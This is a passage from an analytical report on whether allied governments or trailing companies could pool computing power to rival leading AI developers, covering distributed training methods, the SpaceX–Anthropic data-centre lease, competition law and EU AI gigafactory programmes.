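A coalition could also look for a method that the leaders aren't using. The *Blueprint* recommends concentrating on promising areas that don't require matching the leaders' scale. Leicht mentions two organisations that are trying something similar, Ami and LawZero, but he considers such attempts unlikely to succeed, though he doesn't estimate the odds.

Past advances give some reason to doubt that better methods can make up for less compute. OpenAI and Google, which both had plenty of compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, reasoning models, and the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size. Epoch AI acknowledges that the original ideas may not have needed much compute, but testing whether an idea still works at large scale usually takes a lot. But smaller developers have more reason to take risks on efficiency, since they lose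 less when a training run fails, and DeepSeek has produced several widely noticed methods.

If a new method made training ten times as efficient, a coalition with a tenth of the leader's compute would be level with the leader only until the leader adopted the same method. Other developers needed only months to follow o1, so the coalition would have to keep its method secret or use those months to gain customers and money. Secrecy would be difficult for a project that shares its work among many governments and universities.

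Projects to find better methods cost far less than matching a leader's compute, so a coalition can afford several. If it backed ten independent projects, each with a 3 per cent chance of a tenfold gain, there would be about a 26 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. The 3 per cent is illustrative, and real projects would often fail for the same reasons, which would lower the combined chance. Even a successful project would need a large cluster to turn its method into a leading model.

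## Can data centres in different places train one model together?

A coalition may have to build several small clusters instead of one large one, because each member will want some of the chips in its own country and few sites can get a gigawatt of power. The cluster of 100,000 H100s that could train Grok 4 in 145 days might become ten clusters of 10,000, each in a different country. Whether those chips could still train one model depends on how much data the sites have to exchange, how often, and over what kind of link.

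### How sites share a training run

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. In each step the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, which says how to change every parameter to reduce the model's errors. Sites usually divide this work by data parallelism, in which each site keeps a full copy of the model:

1. Each site processes its share of the batch and calculates its own gradient.
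2. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
3. Each site applies the average to its copy, so all the copies stay identical.

Exchanging gradients is the slow part over long distances. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, a gradient is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Sending it takes 160 seconds at 100 gigabits per second and 1.6 seconds at 10 terabits per second.

DeepSeek's V3 took about 235,000 training steps, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If the ten-country run needed as many, its 145 days would allow 53 seconds of computing per step. Waiting 160 seconds after every step would lengthen the run to about 580 days. On the faster link, the exchanges would add only four days. The real delays would be somewhat longer, because each link carries 1.8 times as much data when ten sites pass updates around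 a ring as it does with two.

### Exchanging updates less often

Sites with slow links can exchange updates less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the method that most later work builds on (the name is short for "distributed low-communication"). Each site first takes many inner steps alone, on its own data, and the copies drift apart. The sites then take one outer step together. Each site m subtracts its current parameters from the shared ones it started with:

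Δₘ = θ(start) − θₘ

The sites average these differences and treat the average as a gradient. A second update rule uses it to update the shared model, keeping some momentum from earlier outer steps. Every site then continues training from the new shared model.

The sites still send one number per parameter, but only once per outer step. If they take 100 inner steps between exchanges, the 160-second transfer adds an average of 1.6 seconds to each inner step, the same as exchanging after every step over a link 100 times as fast. Douillard and colleagues found that eight workers could train a model as good as one trained in the usual way while exchanging 500 times less data.

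A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the model into fragments and sends them at different times while the chips carry on computing. It also shortens each number it sends to 4 bits. Epoch AI puts the combined saving at about 100-fold. There isn't much room to shorten the numbers further, because in Google's tests 4 bits raised the model's error by 0.09 per cent but 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent.

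Those tests come from *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, 2026), which describes a version where sites no longer wait for one another. A central program collects a fragment of the model from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and sends back the updated fragment. In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centres, this method needed links of 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for data parallelism.

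Larger models need faster links, though still not unusual ones. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated training a model with 405 billion parameters. Keeping the chips computing 95 per cent of the time required 324 gigabits a second with data parallelism and 13 with DiLoCo at 300 inner steps.

### The cost in model quality

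DiLoCo trains a model differently from data parallelism, so it can produce a worse model from the same data. Charles and colleagues measured the effect for models of different sizes, with 30 inner steps between exchanges. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was with DiLoCo. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a positive number means DiLoCo produced the worse model.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
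|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and mostly shrinks as models get larger. With four copies, it stopped shrinking at 10 billion parameters. This may not mean much, because Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for the two largest models from smaller models instead of tuning them directly.

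Reducing loss takes a lot of compute, so even a 1 per cent difference matters. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted for ordinary training, the 1.1 per cent penalty with eight copies is equivalent to losing about a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI is more pessimistic, estimating from the same research that going from one site to eight is like dividing the compute by 1.5. On that rule, ten sites would need nearly 1.6 times as much compute as one, and 10,000 sites about six times as much.

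Google's newer results are better. With eight separate groups of chips, a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and 55.3 on image benchmarks, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for data parallelism. With 16 groups, a smaller model did slightly worse. Of the runs whose training data Google reports, the largest trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. It took about 3 × 10²² operations, less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's total. Nobody has published a test anywhere near the size a coalition would need.

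A coalition could avoid most of this uncertainty by paying for better links. If ten sites did need 1.6 times the compute, the coalition would have to buy nearly 60,000 more H100s, for over $2 billion. By the figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, laying 4,800 kilometres of new cable costs about $250 million, and one pair of fibres can carry 51 terabits a second, five times what the trillion-parameter example needs. Some of the cable may already exist, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) mentions the large amount of unused "dark fibre" in the United States, which hyperscalers could use for this. Fast links and ordinary data parallelism therefore look like the safer choice for a planned network of large sites. DiLoCo is more useful where links are slow or machines join and leave.

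### What large companies do

Leading developers already train across several buildings. According to Epoch AI, Google used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data-centre buildings. Google also trained its first Gemini model in more than one data centre, although according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, it isn't clear how many there were or how far apart. Nvidia has tested splitting the training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart.

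Microsoft plans to connect its large AI sites into one network for training. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies. The network would extend well beyond the 20 miles that Asterisk gives as the reach of a single cluster. Chips that share the work of one copy of the model have to be close together, but whole copies can be much further apart.

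Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would sit beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and a 4,800-kilometre fibre network would connect them. In about 100 days, the sites would train a model with 72 trillion parameters using 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 100 times as many as were used to train Grok 4.

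Each step would take about 5 seconds, because increasing the batch size stops being useful beyond a certain point. Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for each exchange, so that the exchanges would add at most 5 per cent to the run. Light takes 24 milliseconds to cover the distance in fibre. Sending the data in the remaining time requires links of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) a second. Such a network would cost about $410 million ($290 million for the cable and $120 million for switches), compared with about $150 billion for the server racks alone.

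The analysis is convincing about cost and physics, but it describes one company in one country. Training would be harder for a coalition with members on both sides of an ocean. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, can carry 200 terabits a second. Even if it used the whole cable, each exchange for the 72-trillion-parameter model would take almost 6 seconds, longer than the computing between exchanges. Each exchange for the trillion-parameter model would take less than a tenth of a second, so distance alone wouldn't rule out a first joint run.

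Companies still prefer one big campus when they can get enough power for it. Each link between sites can fail, getting permits for cables across several jurisdictions is complicated, and a future training method might need more communication than a scattered cluster can handle. Epoch AI expects developers to split their clusters mainly above 10 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so developers haven't run out of large sites yet.

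### Experiments over the internet

Smaller groups have tried the much harder task of training on scattered machines with ordinary internet connections. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI calculates that at that speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 with plain data parallelism would take 5,000 years.

Prime Intellect, a start-up that builds tools for this kind of training, used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The machines alternated between training separately for about 38 minutes, or 100 inner steps, and exchanging 8-bit updates for 7 minutes. Epoch AI estimates that the model would score around 98 on its capabilities index, similar to a conventionally trained model of the same period that used about as much compute, so spreading out the machines doesn't seem to have hurt the model much.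 But Grok 4, which was trained with over 8,000 times as much compute, scored 147.

Nous Research also used decentralised training to make Consilience, a larger model with 40 billion parameters. Pluralis Research trained an 8-billion-parameter model by a different method, in which each machine holds only part of the model. Epoch AI estimates that these runs and INTELLECT-1 each used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total or less.

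The largest active network Epoch AI found in December 2025 was Templar, which Covenant AI was using to train a 72-billion-parameter model. It ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about as fast as 2,250 H100s running at the speed assumed for Grok 4's training. At that rate, training Grok 4 would take almost 18 years. Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta was about 300 times as fast. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that this site could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month.

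In the largest recent experiment published by a leading developer, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four American regions, connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was about as fast as it would have been in one data centre, while data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The Google team calls the comparison with data parallelism somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large run would reserve faster links in advance.

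The compute used in decentralised training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest ordinary runs. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at less than three times Templar's speed. But Epoch AI is fairly optimistic about the technical side, which is more relevant to governments because they could buy the chips and reserve the links between data centres.

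### What is harder for a coalition

A company can fill all its sites with the same chips, while coalition members may bring whatever they already own. In ordinary data parallelism, the fastest site waits for the slowest. Google tested its newer method on two generations of TPUs, with the slowest group 18 per cent behind the fastest and extra variation added on purpose. When every group had to wait for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time. Letting the groups run freely, with a short grace period for late updates, raised this to 100 per cent without a clear loss of quality. Without the grace period, the average image score fell from about 37 to 26.

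But both kinds of TPU run Google's software. Combining Nvidia, AMD and Google chips would probably take much more engineering, because each type of chip needs its own version of the training program and small differences in how the chips do arithmetic are hard to trace.

Chip failures matter less at a coalition's size than Google's announcement might suggest. The announcement says chips spend 88 per cent of their time on useful work with the new method, against 27 per cent with data parallelism. Those figures come from a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so that one fails every 26 seconds. The 27 per cent also assumes a system that can't carry on with fewer chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives 58 per cent for one that can. With 150,000 chips, the new method reaches 98 per cent and data parallelism 88 per cent. The difference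 is still useful, equivalent to about 15,000 chips, but a coalition could manage without it.

Scheduling is a bigger problem if members only lend their machines. A national computing centre might offer its chips at night and take them back in the morning. Google simulated this by starting with four groups of chips and adding more for part of the run. When the extra groups doubled the compute available, its method finished in 75 per cent of the original time. Data parallelism was no faster, because it had to stop and send the model to each new group. Google's method would also help if a member withdrew for political reasons, since the run could continue on the remaining sites.

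Security may be the hardest problem. With data parallelism or DiLoCo, each site holds a full copy of the model, so ten countries would have ten copies to protect. A thief would only need to break into the weakest site. Any member could also leave and keep its copy. A compromised site could send harmful updates, which the others would average into the shared model.

Pluralis's method gives each machine only some of the model's layers, so no machine holds a full copy. In principle, a coalition could divide its model the same way, so that no country could run it alone. But the sites would then have to exchange data within every training step, and losing one site could stop the run. Either way, ten governments would have to agree on common rules for staff vetting, encryption and inspections, while a company can impose them on all its sites.

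### Work that spreads more easily

Much of a developer's work needs less communication between sites than pre-training, the main phase in which the model learns from large amounts of text. The simplest case is inference, because a site with a copy of the finished model can answer its users without exchanging anything with the other sites. A coalition could therefore serve each country from its own data centre.

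Reinforcement learning is almost as easy to spread across sites. Most of the work is using the model to generate attempts at a task, which a program then scores. Only the last stage, adjusting the model to favour the better attempts, needs closely connected chips. The sites generating attempts send back plain text. A billion tokens take up about 4 gigabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link carries in about a third of a second. These sites also need new versions of the model, but they can keep generating attempts with one that is a few steps out of date while the next arrives.

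Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by using more than 800 machines in different places to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that generated attempts at problems used four times as much compute as those that did the training, so about four-fifths of the compute could be almost anywhere. Prime Intellect centralised training for the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, which suggests that even a company specialising in scattered training finds one site more convenient when it can get one.

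Research experiments can also run separately as long as each fits on one site. The final training run is a small part of research compute, so most of a joint developer's work might never require linking sites across borders. A coalition could do its pre-training at one large site, or at a few connected by fast fibre, and use its other sites for reinforcement learning, experiments and inference. This matters for the European Union's planned AI gigafactories and for a Nordic bid to spread one gigafactory over several sites.

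At least one site would still have to be large. A single site would need about 53,000 H100s to do all of Grok 4's training within the practical limit of about nine months. It would need fewer if other sites generated the attempts used for reinforcement learning.

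## Would companies behind the leader pool their compute?

Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI together used about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to OpenAI's 1.7 million and a third more than Anthropic had. They could have tried to catch up by pooling the chips they already had, but SpaceXAI instead rented much of its compute to Anthropic.

### The Colossus lease

xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to train its Grok models. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that it has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips of several generations, which Epoch AI counts as about 300,000 H100e. In May 2026 SpaceX leased all of Colossus 1 and part of the newer Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX kept the rest of Colossus 2 and was training Grok 5 there, according to a passage from its prospectus that Willison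 (2026) quotes.

By October Anthropic had expanded its lease, agreeing to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, two and a half times the original rate. Google signed a similar contract in June, at $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips. Google, which owns about 5 per cent of SpaceX, described the deal as short-term "bridge capacity" for its business customers, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*.

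Renting out compute took SpaceX's AI division from a $2.5 billion loss in one quarter before the lease to its first profit in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue that quarter was about $7.56 billion, up nearly 830 per cent in a year (Business Today, *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*, 2026). A single customer paid SpaceX about $5 billion, equal to two-thirds of the division's revenue. SpaceX hasn't named the customer, but Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic (reported in Stanciuc, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, 2026).

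### Is Anthropic paying too much?

If all of the original $15 billion a year paid for Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying $50,000 a year for each H100e, or about $5.70 an hour. The hourly price would be about 2.4 times the $2.35 that SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives for a one-year H100 contract in March 2026. But $5.70 is an upper bound, because the $15 billion also covers part of Colossus 2.

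The final prospectus allows a better estimate. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter comparing the two companies' filings, reports that the lease covered about 325,000 chips in June. About 105,000 must be outside Colossus 1. If those are Blackwell chips, which count as roughly 2.5 H100e each, the whole lease comes to about 560,000 H100e and the price falls to around $3 an hour. The table compares prices in the two SpaceX contracts with other chip rental prices.

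| Chip and type of price | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 |
| H100, actual transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 |
| H100, median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 |
| H100, prepaid block at Amazon, 2026 | $5.97 |
| Anthropic's lease on its June terms, mixed chips | $5.27 |
| B200 (Blackwell), November 2026 | $9.52 |
| B300 (newer Blackwell), November 2026 | $10.85 |
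| Google's contract, chip type unknown | $11.46 |

The October prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the November ones from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and Amazon's from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices*.

At $3 per H100e, Anthropic's premium over the March contract price is about 30 per cent. Epoch AI suggested that the premium might be large, but 30 per cent isn't much for a very large cluster that was already running when other suppliers had sold out. Google probably paid well above the market rate at first. It signed in June, and B200 rents have more than doubled since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

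### Why a landlord can earn more than a partner

Anthropic can afford these rents because customers want its models. In the second quarter of 2026, it had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). That is about two dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on compute. SpaceX was losing money on Grok. The same chip was therefore worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX, and both could gain from a lease.

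A partnership with Meta would have had to earn SpaceX more than its $15 billion a year in rent. If the two companies had put their AI units into a joint developer and divided the profits according to the compute each had used at the end of 2025, SpaceX would have received 38 per cent. To match the rent, the joint developer would have had to earn about $39 billion a year before paying for chips. Anthropic's revenue, after partner fees and marketing but before compute and salaries, was running at about $27 billion a year in the first half of 2026. The joint developer would have needed almost one and a half times as much, with models that customers liked less.

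The lease is also much easier to undo. After an initial period, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's explanation that SpaceX asked for the short term because it "might need it back" if compute became very scarce. SpaceX also told the American securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the chips. A company that had merged its researchers and equipment with Meta's would find it very hard to take them back in three months.

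SpaceX may be using the rent to pay for another attempt at the frontier. By March 2026 its AI division had about a gigawatt of capacity, having invested about $20 billion since the start of 2025, on top of what xAI spent on Colossus 1 in 2024. Even so, rent of $15 billion a year would cover much of the cost within a few years. Rental income also helps SpaceX borrow. Musk says that lenders have almost stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centres alone, and that SpaceX has secured $40 billion of debt to buy more chips. SpaceX has been planning to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100e.

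Renting to Anthropic strengthens a competitor of SpaceX. On the end-of-2025 figures, moving Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic raises Anthropic's compute from about twice SpaceXAI's to nearly five times. SpaceX would have more reason to refuse if refusing kept Anthropic small, but Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so refusing would have delayed Anthropic and cost SpaceX the entire rent. Every other owner of spare chips faces much the same choice, so even owners who would prefer a weaker leader have good reason to rent to it.

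Anthropic is uneasy about the arrangement too. It warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could put their own needs first, or learn about its plans from the compute it orders. Anthropic has therefore started a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners build and run data centres for it, and has agreed to $125.2 billion in lease payments over five years. If that works, it may eventually need less of its rivals' capacity.

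A coalition could also rent compute from SpaceX, which already rents to Reflection AI, a much smaller American developer, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). At October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour, renting as much compute as OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025, about 900,000 H100e, would cost nearly $22 billion a year. Finding that many chips in one place without outbidding Anthropic would be harder.

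### Are chips enough?

xAI is the best evidence that a newcomer with enough chips can catch up. Musk founded it in 2023, and in July 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, placed Grok 4 first when it came out. So a new team with a very large cluster matched the leaders once, in a little over two years.

xAI couldn't keep pace. In October 2026, Khaleej Times described Grok as overshadowed by the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Even Grok 4, an earlier success, took about a hundred times the training compute of an Alibaba model that nearly matched it. A shortage of chips may explain part of xAI's later trouble, because it had only about a third of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. But xAI probably wouldn't have rented out Colossus 1 if it had believed chips were its main problem.

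Meta's case suggests more clearly that staff and methods can hold a developer back. At the end of 2025, Meta owned more compute than OpenAI used, though about half of Meta's went to choosing posts and ads. Llama 4, the model Meta released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. Meta responded mainly by recruiting. It paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its new lab. Mark Zuckerberg also offered researchers enormous pay.

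In May 2026, Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. It was too early to tell whether Meta would succeed, because its lab was less than a year old and its large contracts for rented compute had only begun in late 2025. Meta had also promised its researchers as much compute as researchers at any competitor had, so it evidently thought it needed both the researchers and the compute.

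Merging the two units would have doubled their supply of chips, which both already had plenty of. It would also have let them share results and avoid duplicating experiments, which could have saved a lot of compute. But neither company had a proven way of staying at the frontier to offer the other. Anthropic and SpaceX were a better match because Anthropic had models that customers wanted and SpaceX had chips. A lagging company with a large cluster might likewise gain more from a small developer with efficient methods than from another owner of chips.

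Musk and Zuckerberg did discuss pooling money. In early 2025 Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI and, according to a later OpenAI court filing, approached Zuckerberg about helping to finance it. Zuckerberg didn't join. But the plan was to buy the leader, which would have given the buyers its researchers and methods as well as its compute contracts.

### Other ways of joining forces

Stargate pools money, land and electricity on a scale that no group of companies behind the leader has approached. It is clearly meant to support work at the frontier, but the developer it supports is OpenAI. It is a good business for the other partners because OpenAI already has enough customers to use the data centres' capacity.

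Two smaller developers, Cohere in Canada and Aleph Alpha in Germany, have also joined forces. Both sell AI to companies and governments that want to keep control of their data, so the combination mainly pools staff, customers and political support, and doesn't bring together enough compute to challenge OpenAI. Aleph Alpha had already stopped trying to compete with OpenAI in 2024, when its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not enough of a business. The two companies can do well in their market without the world's best model.

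Mistral, a French developer, has stayed closer to the frontier race. In September 2025, ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral for a stake of about 11 per cent. The deal pools money and gives ASML a partner for using AI in its own products. 100,000 H100e cost about $4 billion, so the whole investment would buy fewer than 40,000. The deal also doesn't give Mistral earlier access to chips, because ASML sells machines to chipmakers and has no AI chips to allocate.

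Companies have cooperated more widely on hardware. AMD, Amazon, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and others support UALink, a shared standard for connecting AI chips that competes with Nvidia's own links. Its first version, published in April 2025, can connect up to 1,024 chips. Members pool engineering work on the standard, but each keeps its own chips and trains its own models. A common standard could make equipment cheaper and help a coalition avoid depending on Nvidia, but the coalition would still have to adapt its software to different chips. Anthropic says its system for dividing work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips took years of investment.

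### What competition law allows

Competition authorities would probably worry less about two followers merging than about a leader buying one of them. Under their 2023 guidelines, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the Herfindahl–Hirschman index by more than 0.01 and leaves it above 0.18, on the scale where 1 means a single owner. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares. Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI had about 6 and 4 per cent of running compute, so merging them would add only 0.005. Merging OpenAI and Anthropic would add 0.016, but the index would still be well below 0.18.

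Authorities could, however, measure the market by sales of leading models to businesses rather than by compute, and a few companies probably have much larger shares of those sales. Meta and SpaceX also own competing social networks, so a full merger would raise questions that have little to do with AI models. The companies could avoid some of those questions by combining only their research.

American antitrust law is fairly lenient toward joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh a project's benefits against its harms instead of treating cooperation between rivals as automatically illegal. Partners who notify the government within 90 days of signing also limit their liability in private lawsuits to actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages. The protection doesn't cover agreements on prices or on who sells to which customers. The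 Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, which left companies less sure of the limits.

The European Union has a more precise rule in its 2023 regulation on research agreements, which exempts competitors from the usual ban on restrictive agreements if their combined market share is at most 25 per cent. All partners must have access to the final results, and after the project ends they must be free to continue research in the same field alone. If they also sell the results jointly, the exemption lasts for seven years after the first sale. A large enough joint developer that operated as an independent business, with its own staff and customers, would usually count as a merger instead.

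Buying chips together is usually acceptable too. In its guidelines, the European Commission considers joint purchasing unlikely to cause harm if the buyers together have no more than 15 per cent of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. A group buying one cluster would be far below that. An agreement among chip owners not to rent to OpenAI or Anthropic would be much riskier, because authorities could treat it as an illegal boycott. That risk would make it hard for followers to agree to hold back the leader, even if each of them wanted to.

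In January 2025, FTC staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received rights to a share of revenue or profits, some influence over the developers, and commitments from the developers to spend much of the invested money on their cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get compute and for the partnered developers to change suppliers. They also warned that the cloud companies might gain access to sensitive information, a risk Anthropic later described to investors. The report didn't find that any of the partnerships had broken the law.

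British and European authorities mostly concluded that these partnerships fell outside their merger rules. The British regulator decided that Google hadn't gained enough influence over Anthropic to justify a merger investigation, and both it and the European Commission found that Microsoft hadn't acquired control of OpenAI. The British regulator didn't rule on Amazon's influence over Anthropic, because that partnership was below the size thresholds for a merger review. Microsoft also hired most of the team at Inflection, a smaller developer, and licensed its technology. The British regulator treated this as a merger, which it approved in September 2024. A coalition that tried to acquire the missing skills in the same way could therefore face a merger review without buying any company.

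## What computing power have allied states pooled so far?

Governments, mainly in Europe, have been sharing computers across borders for years, but their programmes divide time on public machines among many separate users. The machines are also small by the leading developers' standards. The most powerful one in the main European programme has the computing power of about 24,000 H100 chips, or 1.4 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Companies trailing the leading developer have mostly rented out their spare chips instead of pooling them.

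### EuroHPC and its AI factories

EuroHPC is a public body through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers. It has deployed 12 of them, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026). It also oversees 19 "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with free support for small companies, and 13 smaller "antennas". Researchers, companies and public bodies apply for computing time in regular rounds, so no single project controls the whole network.

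The EU provided half of the €1.5 billion invested in the first seven AI factories, according to EUbusiness. Countries without their own site could join another country's. Evertiq reports that Portugal, Romania and Türkiye joined the one in Barcelona, while Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland joined the one in Kajaani, Finland.

Gibson (2026), in *AMD to power Europe’s next-gen LUMI-AI supercomputer*, reports that EuroHPC has signed a contract with the manufacturer Bull for LUMI-AI, the Finnish site's next supercomputer, and expects a tenfold increase in AI capacity. According to Rißka, in *LUMI AI Factory*, it will use AMD chips, cost €387.8 million and start in 2027. At $1.15 to the euro and the $4 billion per 100,000 H100e assumed for the Grok 4 cluster, that money would buy roughly 11,000 H100e. The estimate is uncertain because newer chips give more compute for the money, but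 part of a scientific supercomputer's budget goes to hardware that AI training hardly uses.

JUPITER, in Germany, is larger. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) put it at around 24,000 H100e and treat it as the most powerful AI factory in Europe. JUPITER would need about 600 days to train Grok 4 if it did nothing else, more than twice the practical limit of nine months. All 12 machines together have at most 288,000 H100e, or 17 per cent of OpenAI's fleet, if none is more powerful for AI work than JUPITER. The true total is probably far lower, since several of them are older and much smaller.

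Canada joined EuroHPC in October 2026. EuroHPC's AI factories serve users who live in participating countries, so Canadians should be able to apply for time on European machines if Canada has the usual rights. Canada couldn't host one of the larger sites EuroHPC is planning, because those must be in EU countries.

### One model on shared machines

EuroHPC has also reserved computing time for one large model. In June 2026 the European Commission chose the EUROPA consortium to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). Domyn, an Italian company, leads the consortium.

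EUROPA gets up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's capacity for one year, according to Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* (2026). This may be the most compute any European AI project has received from a public programme, according to a secondary source cited in aicentral's *Sovereign Compute*. But EuroHPC's capacity is at most 288,000 H100e, so EUROPA's share is at most 7,200 H100e. Domyn also has its own cluster of 5,760 Blackwell chips, which at roughly 2.5 H100e each is about 14,400 H100e, at least twice the public award.

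With 7,200 H100e running for a year at the speed assumed for Grok 4, EUROPA could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a fifth of Grok 4's total. That could still be enough for a good follower model, since a quarter of it would cover the final training run of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 almost four times. Matching Moonshot's methods while meeting the Commission's conditions on languages and openness will be harder. The Commission chose only one winner, so aicentral warns that nothing would replace the project if it failed.

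### The call for gigafactories

In July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids to build up to seven much larger sites, called AI gigafactories. Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies would build and run them. The EU and the participating states would promise to buy compute time but wouldn't own the chips. Having a guaranteed customer makes it easier for the builders to raise private money. EuroHPC's governing board will rank the bids, and EuroHPC will sign the contracts on the states' behalf. Eighteen EU members have signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

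The sites would grow in two phases. The table combines the EU funding per site from ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* with the minimum sizes in the tender documents. The first-phase minimums come from Agence Europe for the large sites and from slides on the Polish government's website, Gov.pl, for the medium ones.

| Sites | Phase one, each | EU money, each | Phase two, each | Further EU money, each |
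|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four medium | 25,000 H100e | €100 million | 75,000 H100e | €400 million |
| Three large | 40,000 H100e | €200 million | 100,000 H100e | €800 million |
| All seven together | 220,000 H100e | €1 billion | 600,000 H100e | €4 billion |

The complete programme would have about a third as much compute as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) states that it would more than double the EU's AI compute. That seems too high if Europe already has about 5 per cent of the world total, or a million H100e, because the programme's 600,000 H100e would then add about 60 per cent.

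Most of the money for the EU's planned AI gigafactories isn't secured. The headline figure is €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and its members and at least €20 billion from private investors (Avcioglu, *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026). Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm (Open Future, *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories*, 2026), and member states are expected to match it. The rest of the public money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which its members haven't agreed on yet.

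If the states match the first €1 billion, the €2 billion would be worth about $2.3 billion. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, that would rent about 96,000 H100s for one year or 19,000 for five years. Spread over five years, the public money closest to being secured would therefore rent less compute than JUPITER already has.

Some states are still arranging their share of the funding. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) kept the deadline for large sites at 3 December 2026 but moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 to give all member states time to finish their national budgets and commit money. A two-month delay is short for a public programme, but it matters because a leading developer's compute can double in six months.

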